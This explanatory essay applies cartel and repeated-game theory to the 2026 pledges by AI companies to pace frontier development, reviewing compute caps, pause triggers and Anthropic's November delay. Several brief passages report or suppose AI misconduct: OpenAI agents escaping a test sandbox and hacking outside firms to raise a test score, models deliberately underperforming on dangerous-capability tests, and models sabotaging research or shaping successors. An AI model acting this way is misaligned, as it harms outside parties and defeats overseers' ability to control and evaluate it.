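# Cartel theory and agreements among AI companies to slow down

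## The 2026 slowdown pledges and what a cartel is

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition among themselves, usually to raise profits. Economists have studied for decades why some cartels last for years and others collapse within months. Their research became relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should build more powerful models more slowly for safety reasons. A restraint agreement is an understanding among AI developers, written or not, to limit how fast they build, use or release more capable models. It would most need to bind the frontier developers, the companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. These include Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind.

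### From June to September 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to pause the whole field together. The call came near the end of *When AI builds itself*, a post by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of Anthropic's research institute. Most of the post describes how much of Anthropic's own work Claude now does, including writing more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Clark and Favaro then discussed what would follow if AI systems began to design their own successors. They wrote that if developers had systems for verifying that others around the world had really slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Neither condition was met at the time.

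Clark and Favaro acknowledged that a joint pause would be difficult. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead, so the incentive to "defect quietly" is enormous. One lab could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which lab is ahead.

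OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. It wrote in a report that democratic governments should make the rules, and that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* contrasts the report with Anthropic's post.

An accident brought the two companies closer. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the episode had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

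A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted under the letter's title listed 1,134 signatures on the first evening, 267 of them anonymous. A day later there were 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic, including that of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, was notably absent.

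Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wanted the means to do it later. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that endorsed the letter as companies, did not call for an immediate slowdown either. Anthropic repeated that the world needs tools for pacing AI progress. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" progress might become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, went further, writing that he would like the labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

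On September 12, Amodei turned from tools to the pace of AI development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense when others first proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two well spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Under his definition of pacing, companies keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps.

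1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult, Amodei wrote, and would need government support. (A lawsuit over the pledges has since followed.)
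3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, whatever its rivals did. The other two were proposals.

Three rivals replied to Amodei's essay the day it was published, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk quoted it on his social network X and added, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

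Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed different things. Musk's endorsement was three words long and did not mention any specific part of the plan. Altman endorsed the goal. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in the following days he also called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would take them too. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Hassabis endorsed a direction and explicitly left the details open.

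None of the four committed his company to a maximum rate of progress, a start date, the delay of any particular model, or a penalty for companies that did not slow down. The one firm promise, from Anthropic and then OpenAI, concerned inspection. An evaluator with a badge and a company laptop can report what happens inside a lab, but cannot report that the lab is moving too fast until someone has set a limit. Berkowitz doubted that the four even meant the same thing by "slow". The same night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the pledges would look like a bid for regulation that favors incumbents. Fortune reported that by about early October the industry was signing on to President Trump's voluntary safety pact. In November, Anthropic announced delays of its own.

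### Cartels, explicit and tacit

Firms in a cartel may fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or cap how much each firm produces. An AI slowdown most resembles a cap on output, because in both cases each member agrees to do less than it could.

Economists and lawyers distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by how the firms arrive at it. In explicit collusion, rivals arrange their restraint by communicating, for example through a meeting, a phone call or a spreadsheet of quotas. In tacit collusion, they maintain restraint by watching and anticipating one another, with no agreement. The usual example is two gas stations on opposite corners. Each owner can see the other's prices and knows that the other would match a cut within the hour, so neither cuts, and prices stay high without the two ever having spoken.

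The difference matters in court. The main US statute forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and does not explicitly require proof that the firms talked. But Chassang and Ortner (2022) write in *Regulating Collusion* that, in practice, a successful prosecution seems to need evidence of overt communication, and unusual pricing patterns alone rarely suffice. Such evidence is hard to get unless an insider comes forward, as happened with the cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive.

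Communication matters in the market too. Chassang and Ortner find it somewhat surprising that firms do not collude tacitly more often, since doing so would avoid incriminating meetings. They suggest that misunderstandings are too damaging, because a firm that misjudges its rivals' intentions loses sales or starts a price war. Laboratory experiments also suggest that communication is an important aid to cooperation. Some firms look for a middle way between tacit collusion and private meetings. On an earnings call, for instance, executives may legitimately discuss strategy with investors while their competitors listen. The September posts were somewhat similar, since each chief executive addressed the public and the other three could read the posts.

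### Why members cheat

Each firm can gain by breaking the understanding, however the firms reached it. Suppose two mining companies sell the same ore, and digging it costs nothing. The price starts at $120 a ton and falls by one dollar for every ton the two companies sell. If they agree to sell 30 tons each, the price is $60 and each company earns $1,800, which is the most the pair can make between them.

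Now one company secretly sells 40 tons, and the price falls to $50 a ton. The cheater earns $2,000 and its partner $1,500. The ten extra tons bring in $500, while the lower price costs the cheater only $300 on the 30 tons it would have sold anyway. Cheating is profitable because the partner bears the other $300 of the loss, with no extra sales to make up for it.

A company also has reason to break the deal if it expects its partner to break it. If the partner sells 40 tons, the company earns $1,500 by selling the agreed 30 and $1,600 by selling 40. When both sell 40, each earns $1,600 instead of the $1,800 they would have earned by keeping the deal. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both break it.

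Cheating is less attractive if the companies will face the same choice again next month. Cartels rely on the threat that a partner who discovers the ten extra tons will raise its own output too, so the cheater has to weigh a gain of $200 now against lower earnings later.

### What a cartel must do, and where it is easy

To make the threat work, a group of rivals has to agree on terms, detect breaches, punish them and cope with outsiders.

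A cartel's members must first agree on what to limit, how much each may have and when the limits change, because without these terms they have no specific promise to keep or break. A company with low-cost mines will want a larger share than one with high-cost mines, and talks can fail over that alone. Clark and Favaro's unanswered questions about what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides are also about terms.

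A breach is a member's secret or open departure from the agreed restraint (economists call it a "deviation"). Secret breaches are harder to deal with because the honest mining company sees only that the price has dropped. Its partner may have cheated, or a steel mill may have bought less ore that month. The longer the company takes to find out, the more a cheater earns, but a cartel that punishes on suspicion alone will start price wars by mistake.

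Punishing cheaters is also difficult, because members of an illegal cartel cannot sue one another for breach of contract. They must punish cheating themselves, usually by returning to full competition for a time. This hurts every member, including those who kept the agreement, and members may not believe a threat that would badly hurt whoever carried it out. Enforcement is already in question for the 2026 plan. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

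Economists call the firms outside a cartel the fringe. These firms can expand or catch up while the members hold back. When a cartel of two mining companies raises the price, a third company has more to gain from opening a new pit. Clark and Favaro feared that a slowdown would let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Amodei had the same worry and concluded that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead their companies hold over Chinese ones.

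Some markets make all this easier than others, and economists look for a handful of features when they judge whether collusion is likely.

- **Few and similar firms.** Three companies can reach a bargain and watch one another more easily than thirty. Each also has a larger share of the joint profit to lose, whereas a firm with a thirtieth of the market gives up little and can win many customers by cheating. If their costs and products are alike, they will tend to want the same terms.
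- **Frequent dealings.** A firm that sells every week gains a week's extra profit before the others can respond. Where one huge contract comes up every ten years, a single breach may be worth more than anything the others can do afterwards.
- **Visible conduct.** Posted prices and published output figures expose a cheater quickly. Private discounts, negotiated customer by customer, do not.
- **Barriers to entry.** These are whatever makes it slow or expensive for a newcomer to start competing, such as the cost of a plant, a patent or a scarce input. High barriers keep the fringe small.

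Each of these features affects a cartel's chances of success, but none decides the outcome alone. Three firms that cannot see one another's prices may fail where ten with public price lists succeed, and high barriers to entry help little if members cannot agree on terms.

A slowdown among AI developers has the same structure as the miners' quota, because they may all be better off if everyone holds back, but each could gain by pressing ahead while the others wait. The rest of the analysis is about whether the comparison holds for this industry, with its few giant companies, its secrecy and a purpose other than profit.

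## When keeping an agreement pays better than breaking it

The mining company that secretly sold 40 tons gained $200 in the first month and put its later earnings at risk. Whether breaking the agreement was worthwhile depends on the size of the gain, how much the company loses each month once its partner stops cooperating, and how much it values later months compared with the first. Friedman (1971) combined these quantities into a single condition in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, and economists still start from it when they study cartels.

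A supergame is an endless series of ordinary games between the same players. The economist James Friedman suggested treating an industry with few firms as a supergame, because the firms compete in every period and know they will face the same rivals in the next. He argued that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in such a game, and wrote of "temptation" instead. The firms need no legally enforceable contract. Each one compares the profit from keeping the agreement with the profit from giving in to the temptation to break it.

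### Deriving the condition

Suppose every firm follows the same rule. It holds back as long as all the others have held back. After the first breach by anyone, it goes back to ordinary competition and never returns to the agreement. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Under it, a firm's profit in any period takes one of three values:

- C is its profit when every firm complies.
- D is its profit in the period in which it breaches while the others still comply. It is the most that a breach can earn.
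- N is its profit in each period after cooperation has collapsed.

D is larger than C, or nobody would want to cheat, and C is larger than N, or nobody would want the agreement.

The remaining symbol, δ (delta), is the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit received one period later. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now and a dollar in two periods is worth 81 cents. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives the formula δ = 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate, so a δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% per period. The discount factor is also lower if the firms may stop dealing with one another. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), play had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and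 after each later one, which amounts to a δ of 0.8.

A firm that always complies earns C now, C next period (worth δC today), C in the period after that (worth δ²C), and so on. Call the total V:

V = C + δC + δ²C + δ³C + …

Multiplying both sides by δ gives δV = δC + δ²C + δ³C + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this equation from the original one leaves V − δV = C, so V = C/(1 − δ).

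A firm that breaches earns D now and N in every later period. By the same reasoning, a stream of N that starts next period is worth δN/(1 − δ) today. Complying therefore pays at least as well as breaching if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying everything by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN. The right-hand side equals D − δ(D − N), so the inequality becomes δ(D − N) ≥ D − C. Dividing by D − N gives

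δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which a firm earns at least as much by keeping the agreement as by breaking it. The numerator is the extra profit in the period of the breach. The denominator is that extra profit plus C − N, the amount the firm loses in every later period. A higher D or N makes the agreement harder to keep, and a higher C makes it easier.

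To test whether an agreement holds, it is enough to check whether a firm gains by breaching once, in the first period. A later breach poses the same choice, because each period before a breach looks exactly like the first. Once the others have gone back to competing for good, the firm can do no better than compete as well, so repeated breaches need no separate check. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, calls this shortcut the single-deviation principle. The punishment is believable because competing is each firm's best choice when the others compete, so no firm has to act against its own interest to carry it out.

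### A worked example

Let C = 10, D = 15 and N = 6, in any unit of profit, and let δ = 0.9. Complying is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Breaching is worth 15 now plus 0.9 × 6/(1 − 0.9) = 54 later, or 69 in total. The firm complies because a breach earns it an extra 5 once but costs it 4 in every later period, and those later losses have a present value of 36.

The critical discount factor is (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56. This corresponds to an interest rate of 80% per period, so with these profits even a rather impatient firm would keep the agreement.

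| Discount factor | Value of complying | Value of breaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 21 |
| 5/9 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.7 | 33.3 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 69 |

The two mining companies can go through the same test. Each earns $1,800 a month if both sell 30 tons and $1,600 if both go back to 40. D has to be the profit from the best possible breach, which turns out to be 45 tons and not 40, and brings in $2,025. The critical discount factor is then 225/425, or about 0.53. Ivaldi and colleagues got almost the same figure, one half, for two firms that sell an identical product at identical cost and compete on price. There a firm can take the whole market for one period by charging slightly less than its rival, after which a price war leaves both with nothing. (The threshold rises with the number of firms.)

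Two companies that fail the test may still be able to keep a milder agreement. Suppose the miners cut back only half as far, to 35 tons each. Each then earns $1,750 a month, which gives it three-quarters of the profit increase from the full cut. Breaking the agreement now gains a company at most about $56, a quarter of what it gained before, and the critical discount factor drops to about 0.27. The MIT chapter concludes more generally that less patient firms can still sustain some restraint, at lower profits. If the same holds in AI, developers too impatient to keep a long pause might still keep a modest slowdown.

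### If the firms meet only once

Game theorists define the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by the order of its four payoffs. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) gives this order in general form. In the notation used here, the payoffs from highest to lowest are D, C, N, and the profit of a firm that complies while its rival breaches. Friedman's condition omits the fourth payoff because a firm considering its own breach never receives it. In the example, that payoff could be any number below 6.

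As with the miners, breaching pays in a single meeting whatever the rival does, so both firms end up with 6 when each could have had 10. Friedman's condition fails here because a firm with no later periods gives no weight to later profit, so its δ is zero, which is below 5/9. Repetition doesn't change the payoffs of the single game, but it gives each firm future profit that it could lose by breaching.

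In theory, repeating the game a fixed number of times does not help firms keep an agreement. If both firms know that the tenth round is the last, both will breach in it, since neither can be punished afterwards. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then change the tenth, so they breach in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) notes that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but limited.

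A firm may keep an agreement because it is unsure what its rival will do. If it thinks there is even a small chance that the rival will hold back until someone cheats, however close the agreement is to ending, it has a reason to keep cooperating for a while. That reason is weaker when the end is near.

AI developers face no agreed last round, but Friedman's condition holds only if they always think another round is likely enough to matter. A developer that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest may not think so.

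### The three profits in AI

For a frontier developer, C is its profit per period while all the leading developers keep to a shared slower pace. D is its profit in the period when it secretly builds a head start, for instance by training a stronger model while its rivals hold back. N is its profit in an open race. The numbers 10, 15 and 6 are chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

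N is the easiest to estimate, because the industry has been in an open race and one of its leaders, Anthropic, has just published its accounts in an S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes almost all of the loss to an accounting rule, which required the company to revalue notes that would convert into shares as its shares gained value. Cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

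Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), a Chinese business article that cites the Financial Times, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. That implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion, before the full cost of investment and some other accounting costs.

This is still one company in one good quarter. N is the average profit across all the periods after an agreement fails, and those periods could be much better or much worse. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its future profit depends on earning far more revenue than it ever has.

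D is harder to estimate. A head start is clearly worth something, but Anthropic's revenue figures don't show how much a company would earn from one secret lead of a few months. Its revenue rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second, helped by Claude's strength in programming, and then grew by only 46% in the third. Huxiu connected the slowdown partly to a new OpenAI model in July that made OpenAI more competitive for some uses. But two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, were also turning to their own tools, and Chinese developers were offering open-source models at low prices.

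Anthropic itself treats falling behind as very damaging. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as describing a business that will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning getting AI systems to improve AI systems. If that is right, a developer that closed the loop in secret while the others waited would gain far more than one period's sales.

The main unknown is C, what a company earns when everyone complies, because no group of frontier developers has ever run its business under a shared limit. Hornstein wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, published in The Information, that it was unclear how the two companies' slowdown pledges would affect their planned share sales. A slower pace could save money on training and computing, but it could also bring in fewer new customers and drive away investors who paid for growth. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic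 will not slow frontier development on its own, and that its plan depends on the rest of the industry except for the embedded evaluators. This is consistent with Anthropic expecting to earn less if it complies while its rivals breach, but it does not show what Anthropic would earn if everyone complied.

The gap matters because C may not be larger than N. In a price cartel it nearly always is, since the members restrict output to raise their profits. An AI slowdown has a different purpose. In the *Falling Behind* experiment, two players who both choose the unsafe option earn more in a single round than two who both choose the safe one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers in which each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount as its rival advances. Both firms earn more when they advance together, so racing is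 more profitable for both than pacing unless the risk of a disaster that ends their profits is high enough.

If N were 11 instead of 6 in the worked example, the critical discount factor would be 5/4. No firm can have a discount factor above 1, so even the most patient firms would not keep the agreement, because it would make them poorer than open competition would. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond immediately, so a firm that breaches the agreement makes no profit before the other responds. The condition for keeping the agreement is then that pacing pays each firm at least as much as racing, provided that the risk of disaster is not so high that a firm would slow down even against a racing rival.

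Outsiders can estimate a range only for the discount factor, using interest rates and the returns investors demand. That estimate also depends on the length of a period and on how long a developer expects the present contest to last. Researchers have to assume values for the three profits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause agreed between two countries, uses assumed national payoffs and illustrative numbers. Researchers can use such models to identify what would make an agreement easier or harder to keep, but not to determine whether the leading developers are above or below the threshold today.

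### What the condition leaves open

The calculation assumes that every firm knows its own payoffs and its rivals'. A developer that cannot estimate its own C can hardly know what Google would earn under a slower pace, or how close Google is to breaking the agreement. *Supergames*, a textbook chapter, notes that few real games meet this assumption exactly and that cooperation may break down as a result. The calculation also assumes that the other firms discover a breach after exactly one period. If discovery takes longer, the cheater collects the payoff of 15 in more than one period.

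An agreement can also fail because its members are too willing to forgive a breach. After a breach, the grim trigger leaves both firms with 6 per period for good, when both could have 10 if they went back to cooperating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that firms able to talk after a breach may therefore never carry out the punishment. In the example, a firm that expected instant forgiveness would cheat, because earning 15 now and 10 in every later period is worth 105, against 100 for complying.

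Even if payoffs are known, breaches come to light in time and punishment is certain, the firms may still not cooperate. When the condition holds, restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its own behavior while the others keep to theirs. But open competition is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because if a firm's rivals will breach in every period whatever it does, its best reply is to breach too.

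Many other equilibria lie between full restraint and open competition. A poor bargain that gave each firm 7 per period, with D and N unchanged, would also pass the test at a δ of 0.9, since complying would be worth 70 and breaching 69. This is an instance of the folk theorem. In Friedman's version, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in the equilibrium of the game played once. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version, in which the outcome only has to give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them, which may be well below N. This always holds with two players, but with more it requires a technical condition that lets players reward those who carry out a punishment.

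Because the theory permits so many outcomes, it predicts very little. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledged that economics offers little help in predicting whether a particular industry will settle on a collusive equilibrium, or which one. For AI developers, a δ of 0.9 and a threshold of 5/9 would therefore remove only one reason to expect an agreement to fail. The developers might still race, or settle on a limit too loose to do much for safety.

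In recent models of AI competition, racing and slowing down can also both be stable. In Gan's model, two countries may be able to support a pause and yet remain in an equally stable race. Fudenberg and Koh found a middle range of disaster risk in which racing and pacing are both equilibria, although both firms would be better off pacing. In one of their numerical examples, a developer with a small lead considers slowing down alone until its rival catches up, then racing again. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both developers racing.

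## Agreeing on what to hold back, with and without talking

Friedman's condition assumes that every firm knows what counts as keeping the agreement. In practice, the firms have to settle that first, and their choice of what to limit affects how easily they can agree and how much the agreement achieves.

### Why price is easy to agree on

Two mining companies can agree in one sentence to charge $60 a ton. Both mean the same thing by it, because a ton of ore from one mine is as good as a ton from the other. A sale at $58 is plainly a breach. If the companies later prefer $65, they only have to change one number.

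Most firms also compete in ways that are harder to put into numbers. Two phone makers could fix the price of a handset at $600 and then compete on cameras, batteries and warranties. To prevent that, they would need a limit for each feature, and the company with the better camera engineers would want a loose limit on cameras and a strict one on batteries. The next generation of phones would have features the agreement did not cover.

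Agreeing to hold back innovation is harder still, because a firm chooses how much to spend on research but not what the research finds. A company that keeps to an agreed research budget may still make a discovery that ruins its rivals, who will struggle to tell whether it was lucky or cheated. A company also cannot undo a discovery, though it can easily reverse a price cut.

### Semi-collusion

Economists call it semi-collusion when firms limit one kind of competition and compete harder in another. Transatlantic airlines did this in 1958. Through their trade association, they had agreed on fares for a new economy class and on serving only sandwiches in it. Some European airlines then served such lavish open sandwiches that Pan American complained, and the association had to rule on what counted as a sandwich.

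Competition of this kind can use up much of what the firms gain from colluding. Suppose the two miners hold the price at $60, so that customers buy 60 tons for $3,600 in total, but do not agree on who supplies whom. Each company spends money on faster delivery, and its share of sales equals its share of the total delivery spending. If one spends x and the other y, the first earns

3,600 × x/(x + y) − x.

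Its best choice of x is the point at which one more dollar of spending brings in one more dollar of sales, which means 3,600y/(x + y)² = 1. When both companies choose this way, x and y both equal $900. Each company then keeps $900 of its $1,800, so faster delivery has halved the pair's profit. A higher margin makes this worse, because each customer is worth more, so the companies spend more to win one.

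In AI, this shift could undermine a restraint agreement or help it. If developers limited the size of their training runs, they could put the effort they saved into getting more out of each run, and the race would continue. If they instead limited research and competed harder on price and service, customers would get cheaper models without the added danger. A safety agreement therefore has to slow the dangerous part of the work, but it can let companies compete on the rest.

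### Four things an AI agreement could limit

AI developers have no obvious measure to agree on, the way mining companies can agree on the price of a ton of ore. The policy writer Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing is popular but that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Developers could agree on limits to training compute, the start dates of training runs, the interval between releases, or the use of new models in their own research.

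**Training compute.** Compute is computing power, usually measured in hours of chip use. A cap can apply to a single training run or to the share of a company's chips used to develop new capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer to cap the share. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one illustration, an unrestricted company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under a cap, these shares become about 20% and 51%.

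Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula that gives a rough idea of the effect. In it, software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If a company cut the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 15% and its labor stayed the same, progress would fall to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its former speed. The real slowdown could be greater, because the labor in the formula includes AI systems, which also need compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of their proposal, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI does most AI research.

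A company could comply on paper by relabeling its work. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely. A company could also buy training data generated by an outside firm's AI, or train on customer conversations that it had logged as customer service. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests forbidding both. Even a company that obeyed every rule would get more from each hour of chip time as its researchers found better methods.

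**Start dates.** A date is almost as easy to state as a price. The developers could agree, for instance, that nobody begins the next large training run before March 1. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of a run, teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text and other data, and later stages train it to carry out tasks. But a company could postpone pretraining and use the later stages to keep improving its existing model. It could also use the delay to run small experiments and improve its data, so that the postponed run produced a stronger model. And a company that would not have been ready before March 1 gives up nothing by agreeing.

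**The interval between releases.** Anyone can count the months between two public releases, so a minimum interval can be checked without inspections. But it doesn't limit development. A company could keep training models on its old schedule, use them only internally, and have each one help build the next. When the interval ended, it might release a model two generations ahead of its last one. Until then, the public and the government would know less than they did before the agreement about what the best models can do.

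**Limiting the use of new models in research** targets the feedback loop in which each model helps to build its successor. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to its own ends. It would also have the greatest effect where AI speeds up research the most, which is where the group sees the most danger.

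A company could get around a waiting rule by exploiting its definition of research. For example, asking a new model to fix the program that assigns jobs to chips might not count as research, yet the repair may speed up every later experiment. A company could also improve its models in steps so small that none of them counted as new, or do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting rule needs verified figures on how companies use their compute, because of these unmonitored chips.

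The compute cap and the waiting rule restrict research most directly of the four. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as similar to the waiting rule or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since the cap slows companies immediately and the wait has more lasting benefits. Both rules need long definitions, whereas a start date or a release interval can be stated in one sentence but leaves most research unrestricted.

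The AI Futures Project's own ideal is the least like a simple numerical limit. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. This limits the danger itself, so companies could comply by using safer methods as well as by slowing down. But two assessors could reach very different estimates for the same company, and companies would press for the lower one.

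### Pausing only when a test fails

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a five-step scheme in which developers would work at full speed until a test found something dangerous, then pause. Felstead calls it the most developed pause proposal in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
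3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and develop safeguards against it.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet thresholds that the scheme defines.

Under the scheme, a failed test starts the pause and reaching a safety threshold ends it, which answers two of the questions Clark and Favaro raised in June. Who decides depends on the version. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself under public pressure. In another, the developers sign a formal agreement to pause. In a third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In the strictest, the law requires developers to test and to pause. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He also notes that the same commitments that would make a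 pause effective increase the antitrust risk.

The third step changes the incentive to report bad news. If only the company with the failed model had to stop, reporting the failure would give its rivals a lead. When they have to stop too, the company loses less by being honest. But a rival can insist that its own model is not similar, and a company can train a model to do badly on purpose when testers look for dangerous skills. The developers would still have to agree on the tests, the thresholds and the meaning of "similar", and each could take longer to negotiate than a price.

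### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave numbers for the slowdown Amodei had called for in September. Two of them apply only to Anthropic.

The first is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between two training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower might expose a company that used such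 a public promise as cover.

The second is a 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", during which Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

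He also proposed a longer wait, required by law, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

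A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used its AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of AI progress, to compare when AI reaches a given level with and without a restriction, under a wide range of assumptions. Those assumptions draw partly on the forecasters' judgment, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this particular delay.

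A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and data until January, and the delayed run can then use whatever they have found. This is the weakness of limiting only the start date. The estimate of two or three days also measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be more valuable than the estimate implies.

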